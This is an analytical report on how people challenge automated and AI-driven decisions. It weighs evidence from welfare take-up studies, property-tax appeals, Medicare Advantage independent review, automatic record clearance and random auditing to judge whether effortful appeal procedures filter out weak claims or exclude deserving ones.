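Judging how well GPC works requires knowing what share of people use it and what share of companies comply. The Consumer Reports study provides neither figure because it did not test an opt-out signal. Counting the browsers that send a signal would be a poor measure of how many people chose to opt out, because some browsers, such as Brave, send it by default, and their users may never have thought about it. In 2025 California passed a law requiring browsers to offer an opt-out signal from January 2027, but offering the setting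 does not mean people will turn it on.

People can also have an agent send opt-outs for them. In a separate study, Consumer Reports signed up 124 Californians with an agent service, which sent opt-outs to 21 companies. Unlike a browser signal, an agent can give a company the person's name and address, which helps the company find records that did not come from a website. But the person has to trust the agent with that information.

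### A signal for automated decisions

People could use a similar signal to tell employers, lenders and insurers that they do not want software to decide their case. They would be easy to identify because applicants give their names anyway. A job site could store the preference and attach it to every application.

Refusing an automated decision may leave someone worse off. Most people lose little when a broker stops selling their data, but someone who refuses an automated loan decision might wait two weeks for an answer they could have had in a minute. The human might also be harsher than the software. The same person could reasonably want an instant decision on a phone contract and a human one on a mortgage, so a single setting for everything would often not match what they want.

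Human review could become slower as more people opt out of automated decisions. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a month and has enough staff to decide 500. If 2% of applicants refuse automation, the staff can handle all 200 cases. If 20% refuse, the backlog grows by 1,500 cases every month. The lender could hire more people, but it could also let the queue grow until applicants gave up and accepted an automated decision.

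Decision-makers might also hold the signal against people who send it. If applicants with poor credit records were more likely to send it, a lender could start to treat it as a bad sign. Applicants with good records would then have a reason to turn it off, which would make it an even stronger sign of a poor record. Hiding the signal from whoever decides the case would reduce this risk, although a manual queue would still reveal who had refused.

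A more specific preference, which lets the organisation use software to approve an application but requires a person to check any refusal, would avoid much of the trouble. It is in effect an appeal filed in advance. If the lender refuses 15% of applicants and 20% of all applicants send this signal, its staff would check about 300 refusals a month instead of deciding 2,000 applications. Everyone else who sent the signal would be approved immediately.

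This version would not satisfy people who object to being assessed by software at all, and it would not catch an approval on bad terms, such as a loan at too high an interest rate. But it would be a fairly safe default, because checking refusals would delay only people the software had already turned down. A complete opt-out from automated decisions, if turned on for everyone, would delay people who never asked for a human decision.

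## Whether effort filters out weak challenges

Each appeal takes a reviewer's time, and some appealed decisions were right. An insurer with staff for 500 careful reviews a month cannot give 2,000 the same attention. If 1,500 are hopeless, the other 500 people have to wait behind them. A form that takes an evening might discourage many people with hopeless cases from appealing. Someone who knows that the insurer has mixed up her records with another patient's would gladly spend an evening proving it. An organisation that defends its paperwork on these grounds may be sincere, and it can cite a respectable economic theory.

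### The theory of ordeals

*Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) is about welfare payments. A government wants to help people who cannot earn much, but it can observe only what people actually earn, so an able person can work less and pass as someone in need. Anything that makes the payment less attractive to these "impostors" lets the government pay more to the people it meant to help. The extreme case is an ordeal, a burden that people must bear to qualify and that benefits nobody.

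Nichols and Zeckhauser suggested that the "tedious administrative procedures" in many programmes might sort people by how much they would benefit. Suppose one eligible person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a payment and another only 10. If the ordeal of applying reduces their wellbeing by 11 units, the first person still ends up 89 units better off, but the second has no reason to apply.

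Ordeals sort people better when they burden the neediest less than others. In one of the paper's examples, Medicaid paid for certain care only in hospital. Most seriously ill people would want to be there anyway, so the rule would burden them little and deter people with milder complaints. But the rule also applied to a little girl with viral encephalitis who would have preferred to be at home, and President Reagan had it waived for her. Nichols and Zeckhauser did not object to the exception, but thought the rule might still be efficient on average. They concluded that such restrictions work only if they impose "substantially greater costs on impostors than on intended recipients".

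Zeckhauser's *Strategic Sorting* later applied the theory to health care, where the most common ordeal is waiting. Subsidies make care cheap for patients, so some will ask for care they hardly value. Waiting discourages these requests without a quota or a higher price.

### When effort separates strong claims from weak ones

Effort filters out weak appeals only if people with strong claims are more willing and able to make that effort than people with weak ones. For example, two patients might each want their insurer to reverse its refusal to pay $2,000, and each might correctly judge their own chances.

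| | Strong claim | Weak claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 70% | 10% |
| Expected gain | $1,400 | $200 |
| If appealing costs each of them $500 | Appeals | Gives up |
| If it costs the first $1,500 and the second $100 | Gives up | Appeals |

In the third row, the paperwork screens perfectly. In the last, it keeps out the wrong person, because the first patient is too ill to collect her records and the second has a relative to handle it. An online appendix by Deshpande and Li shows that the prediction of the economic model behind ordeals can also reverse. A burden that takes time deters more able people most, because they could be earning more, but one that takes mental effort may instead deter less able people.

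Even if everyone faces the same costs, effort selects for large claims as well as strong ones. Someone with a 90% chance of winning $600 expects to gain $540, while someone with a 10% chance of winning $10,000 expects to gain $1,000. A procedure that costs $700 deters the first person but not the second. Concentrating reviewers on large sums may be worthwhile, but it is a different aim from filtering out weak claims.

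For effort to filter out weak challenges, people also have to know how strong their claims are. A patient whose refusal letter gives no usable reason can only guess, and a discouraged patient with a good case will underestimate it.

Using effort to filter out weak challenges also raises an ethical objection. *Ethics of Economic Ordeals*, the introduction to a journal symposium, asks whether some burdens, such as denigration or physical pain, are normally wrong to impose however useful they are. It cites the argument that make-work humiliates people who are already entitled to a benefit. The objection seems stronger for appeals, because the person doing the work may be correcting the organisation's mistake.

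### Offering help to people who had not applied

Two large studies of US welfare programmes, both analogous evidence, tested whether application costs keep out the right people.

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, studied nearly 32,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania. All were on Medicaid and probably qualified for food aid from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), but did not receive it. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group received a letter saying they probably qualified, with a government phone number for applying. The second received an almost identical letter with the number of a charity, whose staff filled in the application over the phone and helped collect the documents. The third, a comparison group, received nothing. The table shows what happened within nine months.

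| | No letter | Letter | Letter and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 7.7% | 14.7% | 23.8% |
| Enrolled | 5.8% | 10.5% | 17.6% |
| Average monthly benefit of those enrolled | $146 | $115 | $101 |

About 30% of people called in response to each letter. Among recorded callers, 60% of those offered help went on to apply, compared with 31% of those who got only information, so the help itself seems to have mattered.

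SNAP pays less to people with more income, so the falling benefits show that the additional recipients were better off. Among people who enrolled without a letter, 19% received only the minimum of $16 a month, compared with 37% of enrollees in the group offered help. The additional recipients were also healthier. This is good evidence for the defenders of ordeals, because the old obstacles had deterred less needy people more than needier ones.

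But the additional applications succeeded almost as often as those made without a letter, at about 73% compared with 75%. For every 100 people offered help, there were 16.1 more applications and 11.8 more enrolments than in the comparison group. In the group offered help, a larger share of rejections came from people who withdrew or missed an appointment, and a smaller share from people who proved ineligible. This suggests that help deterred some ineligible people from applying, but also attracted some who were less committed to completing the process.

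### Closing the offices that gave help

*Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) studied the effects of closing 118 local US Social Security Administration offices. These offices helped people apply for disability benefits but did not judge their medical condition. The study compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs at least two years later.

Applications fell by 10% but approvals fell by 16%, which amounted to 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer approvals per quarter in each postal area. If all the lost approvals came from people who no longer applied, about 79% of the missing applicants would have qualified, versus about 55% of applicants in the comparison areas.

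Deshpande and Li also sorted applicants by how their cases ended, as a measure of how severe their conditions were.

| Result of the application | Fall in applications |
|---|---|
| Never approved | 5% |
| Refused at first, approved on appeal | 34% |
| Approved at first, recovery possible or expected | 17% |
| Approved at first, no recovery expected | 3% |

The largest fall was among people who would have won only on appeal. People with the clearest cases and people with no case were least affected. Some of those who would have won on appeal may have stopped applying, as the researchers believe. Others may have applied, been turned down and not appealed because they had no office to help them, which would move them from the second row of the table to the first. Either way, people whose claims would eventually have been accepted went without the benefit.

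The added burden was modest. Drives to the nearest office became about 10 minutes longer, waits there about five minutes longer, and applications took about three more days to process. Deshpande and Li attribute just over half of the fall in applications to congestion at the remaining offices, and only 4% to distance. They calculate that people acted as if their time were worth about $100 an hour, much more than most could earn. People who carefully weighed costs against benefits would be unlikely to value their time that highly, so the effort was probably a poor test of how much people needed the money.

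Whether the closures did more harm than good depends on who deserves help. Using the government's standard, Deshpande and Li put the social costs of the closures at 5.4 times the benefits. If only people with the most severe conditions deserved help, the benefits would exceed the costs, because the closures barely affected that group. An organisation that wanted to hear challenges only to the most obvious errors could therefore cite this finding as some support for making challenges harder.

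### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies measure targeting differently. Deshpande and Li use the share of applicants who qualify. By that measure, the Pennsylvania help made almost no difference, since about 75% of applicants succeeded without it and 74% with it. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo use how poor and ill the recipients are, and by that measure the help made targeting worse.

Studies that use the same measure still partly disagree. In Pennsylvania, removing obstacles brought in better-off people, whereas the office closures mainly kept out people with little education and low earnings. The closures reduced applications by 14% among people who had not finished high school and by 5% among college graduates. Deshpande and Li also cite an Indonesian experiment that supports the ordeal theory. When households had to apply for welfare in person instead of being enrolled automatically,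 richer households were more likely to drop out.

The most likely explanation is that the change in effort affected different people in each study. To get help in Pennsylvania, people first had to open a letter and make a phone call. About 70% never called, and they seemed needier than those who did. The offer removed one obstacle but left another for the people struggling most. The office closures, by contrast, took help away from people who already relied on it. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but it fits both results.

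Deshpande and Li's measure is more useful for appeals, because a wealthy patient whose insurer wrongly refuses a scan still has a sound claim. But the Pennsylvania result suggests that help can correct more mistakes and still miss the people with the greatest need.

### Inequality in who appeals

Property tax appeals, which resemble challenges to AI decisions, provide evidence on whether the people with the best claims come forward. In *The Assessment Gap*, Avenancio-León and Howard found that Black and Hispanic residents of the US pay 10% to 13% more property tax than others for the same public services, partly because official valuations reflect the character of a neighbourhood less than market prices do. These owners appeal less often than others, although they would be expected to appeal more often if effort filtered out weak claims.

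Holz and colleagues recruited 1,844 homeowners by post for an experiment in Indianapolis in 2022 and 2023. Among minority (Black and Hispanic) homeowners, 40% had known they could appeal, compared with 64% of the others. Minority owners were about 24 percentage points more likely to say they wanted to appeal. Yet among owners who received no help, 6.1% of minority owners appealed, compared with 7.3% of the others. The size of that gap is very uncertain because only five of the 82 minority owners in this group appealed, although earlier research also found a gap.

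A step-by-step guide and information about the likely savings raised the appeal rate by 29 points among minority owners and 34 points among the others. The researchers also offered some owners a kind of insurance. Those who appealed had a one-in-four chance of being guaranteed a gain of at least $75, with the researchers making up any shortfall. This raised appeals by a further 14 points among minority owners and had no additional effect on the others. Holz and colleagues infer that minority owners expected the county to treat them unfairly, since the insurance would pay even if it did. The data did not support other explanations they checked, such as differences in home values or attitudes to risk.

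That expectation may have been realistic. The help led to more successful appeals only among non-minority owners, although minority owners chose similar evidence. In a separate test, county assessors were less likely to answer emails asking for advice when the sender's name suggested a minority homeowner. The findings on success are preliminary because they cover only the 2022 participants, and the county had decided only about a third of their appeals. If the findings hold up, making it easier to appeal would widen the gap in tax bills.

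Women were also less likely than men to appeal (4.8% versus 8.4%). Learning how often appeals succeed and how much they save raised the women's rate by about 11 percentage points and had no clear effect on the men's. The women who responded had apparently been too pessimistic about appealing, and that pessimism is not evidence of how strong or weak their claims were.

Wealthier homeowners have more to gain from a protest even when the errors are proportionally the same. In Dallas County, an average successful protest saves the owner of a $100,000 house less than the estimated cost of the effort, but saves the owner of a $500,000 house about $820.

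Large owners can also spread the work of learning the procedure over many properties. In Memphis, companies that rent out houses appeal at roughly six times the rate of homeowners, according to research by McCanless cited in a summary of the Dallas chatbot trial by Holz and colleagues. A professional who files hundreds of appeals a year would probably appeal more often than a homeowner even if their valuations were equally accurate, though the valuations of the companies' houses might also be wrong more often.

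### Counting the added appeals

An organisation that simplifies its appeal form will probably see a smaller share of appeals succeed, and may conclude that the new form attracts weak cases. To check, it needs to look only at the appeals it would not have received with the old form. Suppose it used to get 100 appeals a month, of which 70 succeeded, and now gets 160. The table shows two possible results.

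| | Old form | New form, mostly sound additions | New form, mostly weak additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 100 | 160 | 160 |
| Successful appeals | 70 | 106 | 76 |
| Overall success rate | 70% | 66% | 48% |
| Success rate of the 60 added appeals | | 60% | 10% |

In the middle column the overall rate falls by four points, yet 36 of the 60 added appeals were sound. The old form had been keeping out more good claims than bad ones. If A is the number of appeals and W the number that succeed, the success rate of the added appeals is

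(W after − W before) ÷ (A after − A before)

The added appeals are worth hearing if the corrections they produce are worth more than the reviews cost. If a review costs $300 and a correction is worth $2,000 to the person, more than 15% of the added appeals must succeed. In the middle column, $18,000 of reviews produces $72,000 of corrections. In the right-hand column, the same spending produces only $12,000 of corrections, so the added appeals are not worth hearing.

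An insurer may also count what it pays out when it loses an appeal. If each loss costs it $2,000, the 36 sound appeals cost $72,000 on top of the reviews, so it would save money by keeping the old form, however good the claims were. This conflict of interest is a reason to ask for supporting figures when a deployer says that its paperwork deters frivolous appeals.

The calculation can go wrong if the number of refusals changes at the same time as the form, so it is best to give the new form to a random half of the people refused and compare the two groups. Better instructions may also help people who would have appealed anyway to win, which would make the added appeals look stronger than they were. The test also relies on the reviewers' judgement, so if assessors in Indianapolis treated minority owners unfairly, some of the unsuccessful appeals there were sound.

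The available results are encouraging. In Pennsylvania, 73% of added applications succeeded. The Dallas letter experiment is closer to the subject, and its extra protests did about as well as other people's. Neither case involved a decision by a modern AI system, and the help offered in both was fairly modest. A tool that writes the whole appeal could attract a different group of people.

### Appeals written by AI

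Patients can already get such tools. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026), published in *TIME*, says that health insurers are using AI to deny care and that patients can use it to contest the denials. Many Texas homeowners who appeal without an agent also use general-purpose AI tools in this way.

If a chatbot can produce a fluent letter in two minutes, writing one no longer shows that a person cares much about the result or has thought about the case. The ordeal theory therefore predicts more weak appeals. But the same tool helps patients who are too ill to write or do not know which facts matter, so it should also bring in strong claims that the paperwork used to stop. Only the success rate of the added appeals can show which effect is larger, and the Dallas chatbot trial recorded just the number of filings.

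Reviewers may also find weak appeals harder to spot. A rambling letter with no documents used to suggest a poor case, though this was unfair to people who write badly. Now a baseless appeal can look as professional as a good one, and may cite an invented policy clause that takes time to check. Reviewers have to rely more on the underlying records, which were always a better guide than the quality of the letter.

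Caseload figures from tribunals and ombudsmen, the independent bodies that handle complaints, can help show what is happening, but a rising total is weak evidence on its own. Suppose an ombudsman's cases rise from 1,000 to 1,300 a year while the share it upholds falls from 40% to 35%. It now upholds 455 complaints instead of 400, so about 18% of the additional ones succeeded. That would suggest a decline in quality, provided that nothing else changed. If insurers also refused more claims that year, the additional cases might have nothing to do with chatbots. The ombudsman would need to know how many claims were refused and which complaints people wrote with AI.

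Delay could harm people even if the added cases were good. If this ombudsman can decide only 1,000 cases a year, the other 300 would take more than three months. People would face less paperwork but a longer wait, which is also an ordeal. Waiting is a particularly bad filter for medical appeals because the patients with the most urgent claims are the least able to wait.

Automated appeals probably won't cancel out automated refusals, because an appeal helps only the people who make one. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 patients, 20% of them appeal and all the appeals succeed. That leaves 800 errors uncorrected. If automation doubles the wrong refusals to 2,000 and AI tools double the appeal rate to 40%, 1,200 errors remain. The appeal rate would have to reach 60% to bring the number back to 800.

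If AI tools help disadvantaged patients least, as seemed to happen with homeowners in the Dallas trial, the errors that remain uncontested will also fall increasingly on people who have the least help and can least afford to pay for care themselves.

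## Review systems that ask less of the person

Clearer letters, shorter forms and chatbots make an appeal easier, but the person still has to start it. An organisation can instead begin the review itself, or the law can let somebody else begin it. How much work is left for the person depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who takes on the work | What the person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
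| Automatic escalation | The deployer sends refusals to a further reviewer | Often, make a first appeal |
| Automatic relief | A public body finds everyone who qualifies | Nothing |
| Random review | Independent reviewers check a sample of decisions | Nothing |
| Group-wide correction | The deployer finds everyone the same fault affected | Usually nothing |
| Burden of proof on the deployer | The deployer has to justify its decision | Object |
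| Collective complaint | A charity, union or public agency brings the case | Sometimes, give permission |

### Sending refusals to an outside reviewer

In Medicare Advantage, the patient or their doctor has to make the first appeal, which the insurer decides. If the insurer upholds any part of its refusal, it must send the file to an independent reviewer that works under a government contract, so the patient does not have to fill in a second form or meet a second deadline. The reviewer has 72 hours to decide urgent requests, 30 days for most other requests for care and 60 days for payment disputes, according to *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*, a guide from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

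KFF notes that neither Medicaid managed care nor the Marketplace has such a rule. *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023), a report by the US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, covers 115 Medicaid plans in 37 states, where people have to request an outside review themselves. In 2019, 14 of those states let patients ask independent medical experts to review a refusal that the insurer had upheld, and every state offered a hearing. The table compares these options with the automatic review in Medicare Advantage.

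| Next stage after the insurer upholds a denial | Share of upheld denials that reach it | Reversed there | Reversals per 1,000 upheld denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic independent review, Medicare Advantage | All | 9% | 90 |
| Optional medical review, Medicaid | 5% | 46% | 23 |
| State hearing, Medicaid | 2% | 38% | 8 |

Optional medical reviews succeeded five times as often as automatic ones, but the automatic reviews produced nearly four times as many reversals per upheld denial.

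An insurer that knows an outsider will read every refusal it upholds also has a reason to decide first appeals more carefully. The inspector general calls this a possible "sentinel effect" and points to the first appeals of 2019, when Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 82% of appealed denials and Medicaid insurers reversed 36%. If real, the effect could account for far more reversals than the outside reviewer makes. For every 100 first appeals in Medicare Advantage, insurers upheld 18 refusals, and the reviewer reversed fewer than two of those. If automatic review explained the whole gap between the two programmes, it would account for 46 of the insurers' 82 reversals.

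But the two programmes differ in many other ways. They cover different patients, and Medicaid insurers refused 12.5% of requests in 2019, compared with 5.7% in Medicare Advantage. CMS audits a sample of Medicare Advantage denials every year, which could make insurers careful even without automatic review. Some insurers also don't fit the pattern. In 2025 UnitedHealth Group reversed 81% of appealed denials in Medicaid, which has no automatic review, while Kaiser reversed only 40% in Medicare Advantage, despite automatic review there.

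A high reversal rate can also mean that the first decisions were careless. The outside reviewer sees only the refusals that an insurer upholds, so an insurer could refuse freely and reverse the refusal whenever somebody appealed. Consistent with this, *Largest MA Organizations Have Disproportionate Denial Rates for Some Post-Acute Care*, from the advocacy group Medicare Rights Center, cites an inspector general's finding that insurers reversed nearly all of naviHealth's denials on appeal.

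A fairer test would follow the same insurers as different states introduced automatic review at different times. The inspector general recommended that CMS require automatic review throughout Medicaid, but CMS did not say whether it agreed.

Even a strong sentinel effect would help only people who make a first appeal. In June 2024, patients or their doctors appealed 18% of Medicare Advantage denials of admission to a nursing facility, and insurers reversed 95% of those, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care. At those rates, out of every 1,000 denials, nine would reach the outside reviewer and 820 would never be appealed.

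An insurer can also dismiss an appeal without ruling on it, for example because it arrived late. A dismissed appeal does not go to the outside reviewer automatically. The patient has 65 days to ask the reviewer in writing to review the dismissal, and so has to do more paperwork after somebody has already made a procedural mistake.

### Formality, expense and delay

The outside reviewer for Medicare Advantage reversed 7.1% of cases in 2016 and 3.0% in 2022, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals for Denied Services or Treatments*, while the number of cases rose from 3.1 to 5.6 per 1,000 members. Both reversal rates are lower than the inspector general's 9%, probably because they include disputes about payment for care already given. At 3%, automatic review would produce 30 reversals per 1,000 upheld denials, barely more than optional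 review produces in Medicaid.

An increase in weak cases does not fully explain the fall. Multiplying the two rates gives about 0.22 reversals per 1,000 members in 2016 and 0.17 in 2022, so the reviewer was also finding fewer mistakes per member. Insurers may have become better at applying the rules, partly because CMS counts the reviewer's verdicts in their star ratings. Or the reviewer, with many more files to read, may have started to accept the insurers' reasoning. MedPAC (2024), which advises Congress on Medicare, found that the reviewer upheld most of the insurers' decisions in 2021, but a high rate of agreement fits both explanations. Kahn (2024), in *Provider concerns with out-of-network MA appeals*, complained to CMS on behalf of a hospital trade group about the reviewer's accuracy and openness, but this complaint deserves some caution because hospitals earn money when such appeals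 succeed.

Planting test cases would show which explanation is right. CMS could mix in files that a panel of doctors had already agreed were wrong refusals, without telling the reviewer which they were. If the reviewer catches a share s of them, then

true error rate ≈ observed reversal rate ÷ s

A reviewer who reverses 3% of real cases but catches only 40% of the planted mistakes is working on a pile in which about 7.5% are wrong. (The formula ignores correct refusals that the reviewer reverses by mistake.)

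The same test would help with AI decisions, because people often defer to a computer's recommendation, a habit called automation bias. A reviewer who sees "high risk, 82 out of 100" at the top of the file may read everything below it as confirmation. Deployers can reduce this bias by having reviewers record their own view of the evidence before they see the software's output.

Automatic review is expensive when few refusals are wrong. Suppose each review costs $300.

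| Share of reviewed refusals reversed | Reviews per reversal | Cost per reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | about 2 | about $650 |
| 9% | about 11 | about $3,300 |
| 3% | about 33 | $10,000 |

At the lowest rate, automatic review makes no sense for a store card. It could still make sense for nursing home care, since Judith Sullivan's 18 extra days cost more than $10,000. Automatic review is also worth more if the prospect of it prevents wrong refusals, which the table doesn't count.

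Each additional stage also takes time. The Medicare Rights Center cites inspector general figures showing that half the appeals over long-term hospital care were answered within six days of the original request, but 16% took ten days or more. For rehabilitation hospitals, 8% took that long. Requiring insurers to pay until the last review ends would shift the cost of waiting to them, but they would then pay for some care that they had rightly refused.

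### Clearing records without a petition

Some rights can take effect without anyone arguing a case. Michigan used to set aside old criminal convictions only if people petitioned for it, and just 6.5% of those eligible cleared a conviction within five years of becoming eligible. On 11 April 2023, the state began to clear many convictions automatically. News From The States reported that nearly 850,000 people had at least one conviction set aside that day and 252,417 people were left with none. Three years later, the total had reached nearly 1.6 million convictions, according to BridgeDetroit, though the number of people is unknown because some had several.

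The City of Detroit's *Michigan's Automatic Expungement Program Assessment* (2025) describes how the program works. Every day, software called the Rules Engine scans the state police database for convictions that meet the conditions on type of offence, maximum penalty and time elapsed. For felonies, it also checks the prison department's records to see whether the waiting period has ended. The police send the courts a daily list. A court can reinstate a conviction that the software cleared by mistake.

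The same package of laws also made more offences eligible, so the 6.5% and the 850,000 are not a clean before-and-after comparison. Still, wider eligibility alone seems unlikely to have brought hundreds of thousands of people to court. Michigan's record clearance law gives relief to people who do nothing, whereas people who did nothing in its unemployment system could end up with a fraud finding.

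Automatic relief misses people whom the rules or the data leave out. *Clean Slate Turns Five* (2026), by Safe & Just Michigan, which campaigned for the law, points out that the law does not cover records of charges that never led to a conviction. The Rules Engine also has trouble with people who were arrested again after the conviction they want cleared. In other states, staff have to process some cases by hand because of old computer systems and incomplete records.

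People may also never find out that their record has been sealed. The Clean Slate Initiative's *Unlocking the Full Promise of Clean Slate* describes interviews with people who held back from applying for jobs because they did not know whether the state had sealed their record. The learning cost now comes after the decision instead of before it. The sealing itself seems to last. The Initiative's *New Research Shows Automated Sealing for Non-Conviction Records Works* reports that a study led by Colleen Chien of the University of California, Berkeley found that automatically sealed non-conviction records stayed sealed. The Initiative promotes automatic sealing laws and paid for the study.

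This evidence applies to AI decisions only by analogy, and clearing criminal records is unusually easy to automate. Whether a conviction qualifies depends mostly on dates and offence codes, but deciding whether an insurer wrongly refused a scan requires medical judgement. Automatic relief would suit AI refusals only where a computer can recognise the fault, such as a file that combines the records of two people with the same name.

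### Random review of uncontested decisions

Reviewing all 3.6 million Medicare Advantage denials that nobody appealed in 2024 would cost more than $1 billion at $300 each. Reviewing 400 of them would cost $120,000 and give a good estimate of how many were wrong. For a random sample of n decisions, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share that the reviewers find to be wrong. The margin is widest when p is 50%, and with 400 decisions it is then 4.9 percentage points. If the reviewers find that 13% were wrong, it is 3.3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many reviews.

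Every decision needs to have the same chance of being selected for the sample. The total number of decisions hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. Appeals can't replace a random sample, however many there are, because patients and doctors choose which denials to contest.

The inspector general did this kind of review in a 2022 study. Its doctors examined Medicare Advantage denials and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have approved them. Insurers reverse a much larger share of appealed denials, about 80%, although the two figures use different standards.

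Only 13 of the 37 states regularly reviewed a sample of Medicaid denials, and several found wrongful denials of drugs, children's health screening or hospital care. One state's audit found that unqualified staff had issued final denials without a medical director. Another nine states reviewed denials only in response to a complaint or known problem, which has the same weakness as relying on appeals.

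A sample can also include approvals, so reviewers can find mistakes in people's favour that no one would appeal. Comparing groups costs more because reviewers may need to read 2,400 files to estimate the error rate to within five percentage points for each of six age bands. Random review corrects very few mistakes on its own. If an insurer makes 100,000 refusals a year and 13% are wrong, reviewing a sample of 400 would correct about 52 of the 13,000 mistakes. Whether the rest are corrected depends on what the insurer does with the findings.

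### Correcting everyone affected by the same fault

One successful appeal can reveal a fault that affected thousands of people. Suppose a lender's software treats a missing rental history as an eviction, and one refused applicant notices. The lender could approve only her loan, or it could also fix the software, then find and rerun the 4,000 other refused applications with the same blank field. If 900 of those results change, her complaint will have corrected 901 decisions, including her own.

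To correct past decisions after repairing its software, the lender needs records of which version made each decision and what information it used. Otherwise it can't tell who was affected. It also needs current addresses, and it has to decide what to do about approvals that the repaired software would refuse. Leaving those approvals in place would be fairer to people who have already spent the money. Some losses can't be reversed, such as a flat that has gone to another tenant.

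The approach can work even when individual errors involve judgement. One state told the inspector general that its independent medical reviews had revealed insurers' criteria that often led to reversals, which the state could then address. Public pressure can also produce a remedy for a whole group. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) mentions the algorithm that set A-level exam grades in the UK. Student protests forced the authorities to withdraw it, which also spared students who had not protested its grades.

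Deployers have a reason to avoid looking for shared faults, because paying one patient just before a hearing costs far less than reopening every similar case. Many people affected by Robodebt had to fight the same unlawful calculation separately before a class action combined their claims. A rule could require deployers, whenever they reverse a decision, to state whether the cause might have affected anyone else and, if so, to check. A supplier that sold a faulty tool to 50 lenders would have to tell all of them about the fault.

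### Making the deployer prove its case

When the evidence is missing, a review still has to decide against one side. Suppose 1,000 people object to decisions, 300 of which are wrong, and the surviving evidence settles only half of the wrong decisions and half of the correct ones.

| Who has to prove their case | Wrong decisions left standing | Correct decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The person | 150 | 0 |
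| The deployer | 0 | 350 |
| The deployer, after it starts keeping evidence for 90% of its correct decisions | 0 | 70 |

Moving the burden of proof to the deployer spares people from having to find old payslips or guess at a model's inputs, but it can also reverse many sound decisions. The last row is the best argument for moving the burden, because only the deployer can keep better records from the start. A sensible rule would also depend on the stakes, since reversing 70 correct refusals is a nuisance for store cards but dangerous for gun licences.

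Stewart describes what can happen when the burden stays with the person, as in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Loomis could not verify his score from COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court called the tool's secrecy a significant problem but still upheld its use. Missing evidence may also slow cases down. In Stewart's collection, 17 of the 28 cases in which people obtained no evidence about the system were still unresolved, compared with 31 of the 140 in which they obtained some.

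Better evidence does not help if the law protects the deployer. All six of Stewart's cases against online platforms involved full scrutiny of the algorithm, and all failed because a US statute shields platforms from liability. A new burden of proof would not have changed those results. It also does not help people who never object, so it works best alongside a review that starts automatically.

### Complaints on behalf of a group

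A charity, union or public agency can bring a complaint that no single person would find worth the effort. It learns the procedure once and spreads the effort over everyone affected. It can also find patterns across many cases. In 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against job discrimination, won a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, whose hiring software had screened out applicants over 55. Stewart attributes the result to the agency's ability to compare many applicants, while each rejected applicant knew only their own result.

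When an organisation complains on people's behalf, how much work it saves them depends on whether it needs their permission. If it does, it first has to find them and explain the case, and some won't reply. The GDPR allows a non-profit to act for people who authorise it, and leaves EU countries to decide whether it may also complain without anyone's authorisation. Complaints made without authorisation can help people who do not know that software harmed them. But those people have no say in the case, and a campaign group may prefer a case that sets a useful precedent to one that gets people their money quickly.

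Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes over AI, in which public-interest groups coordinated related claims, filed class actions and took complaints to regulators. The organisations they challenged often denied responsibility, played down the harm, kept their systems secret, or made small concessions to buy time. The groups often won only partial victories, and organisations needed further pressure before they carried out promised changes. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with no office or assets in the EU, did not comply with fines under the GDPR.

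The study gives direct evidence of how collective complaints about AI work and how organisations resist them. It can't show how often these complaints succeed, because Pi and colleagues deliberately chose varied, well-documented cases, mostly from incident databases, earlier research and the news. A complaint that a regulator quietly ignored is unlikely to have made the news.

### Sludge audits

A sludge audit is a step-by-step review of a procedure to judge whether each demand on the user is worth the trouble it causes. Someone goes through the procedure as an ordinary user and records every screen, document, phone call and wait. The organisation then looks at where people give up, and asks the staff responsible for each demand what it achieves.

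Suppose 1,000 people start an insurer's appeal form each year and 300 quit when they learn they must mail a signed copy. If the insurer caught only two false appeals through the signatures last year, it should probably accept electronic signatures instead, but the case for requiring signed copies would be much stronger if it had caught 200. The insurer could remove the step for a random half of users to see how many of the 300 would have finished without it.

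In checks on Medicaid insurers between 2017 and 2019, 30 of the 37 states found administrative problems with the insurers' decisions or appeals, according to the inspector general. Some notices were hard to understand, or didn't explain the reason for the refusal or how to appeal. One state found that its insurers had not given the deadline for requesting a hearing. One insurer allowed itself 24 hours for decisions that it had to make in 30 minutes. States can also cause such problems themselves. A notice template from Pennsylvania's Medicaid agency did not mention the right to a hearing.

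The inspector general also listed what a hearing demands of patients. They have to know that hearings exist, apply in time, go through any mediation the state requires, collect their records, present their case and wait up to 90 days. Only 2% of upheld denials reached a hearing. These demands plausibly explain the low figure, but the inspector general did not measure which step stopped people or whether fixing the notices led more of them to appeal, as a full audit would.

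An organisation that audits its own appeals process may conclude that every step is necessary, particularly if appeals cost it money. An outside auditor, or volunteers like those who tested data brokers for Consumer Reports, would be harder to satisfy. Auditors also need to look beyond records of where people abandon the form, because those records leave out anyone who never opened the notice.

### The counts a deployer should publish

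Deployers could publish a few numbers that show at what stage challenges stop. For each main group of people affected, they would need at least the number of adverse decisions, notices opened, and challenges begun, completed and won, along with the time taken. The figures below are invented.

| | Applicants who use English | Applicants who use another language |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse decisions | 10,000 | 2,000 |
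| Notices opened | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Challenges begun | 1,200 | 150 |
| Challenges completed | 1,000 | 60 |
| Challenges won | 600 | 36 |
| Median days to an answer | 20 | 45 |

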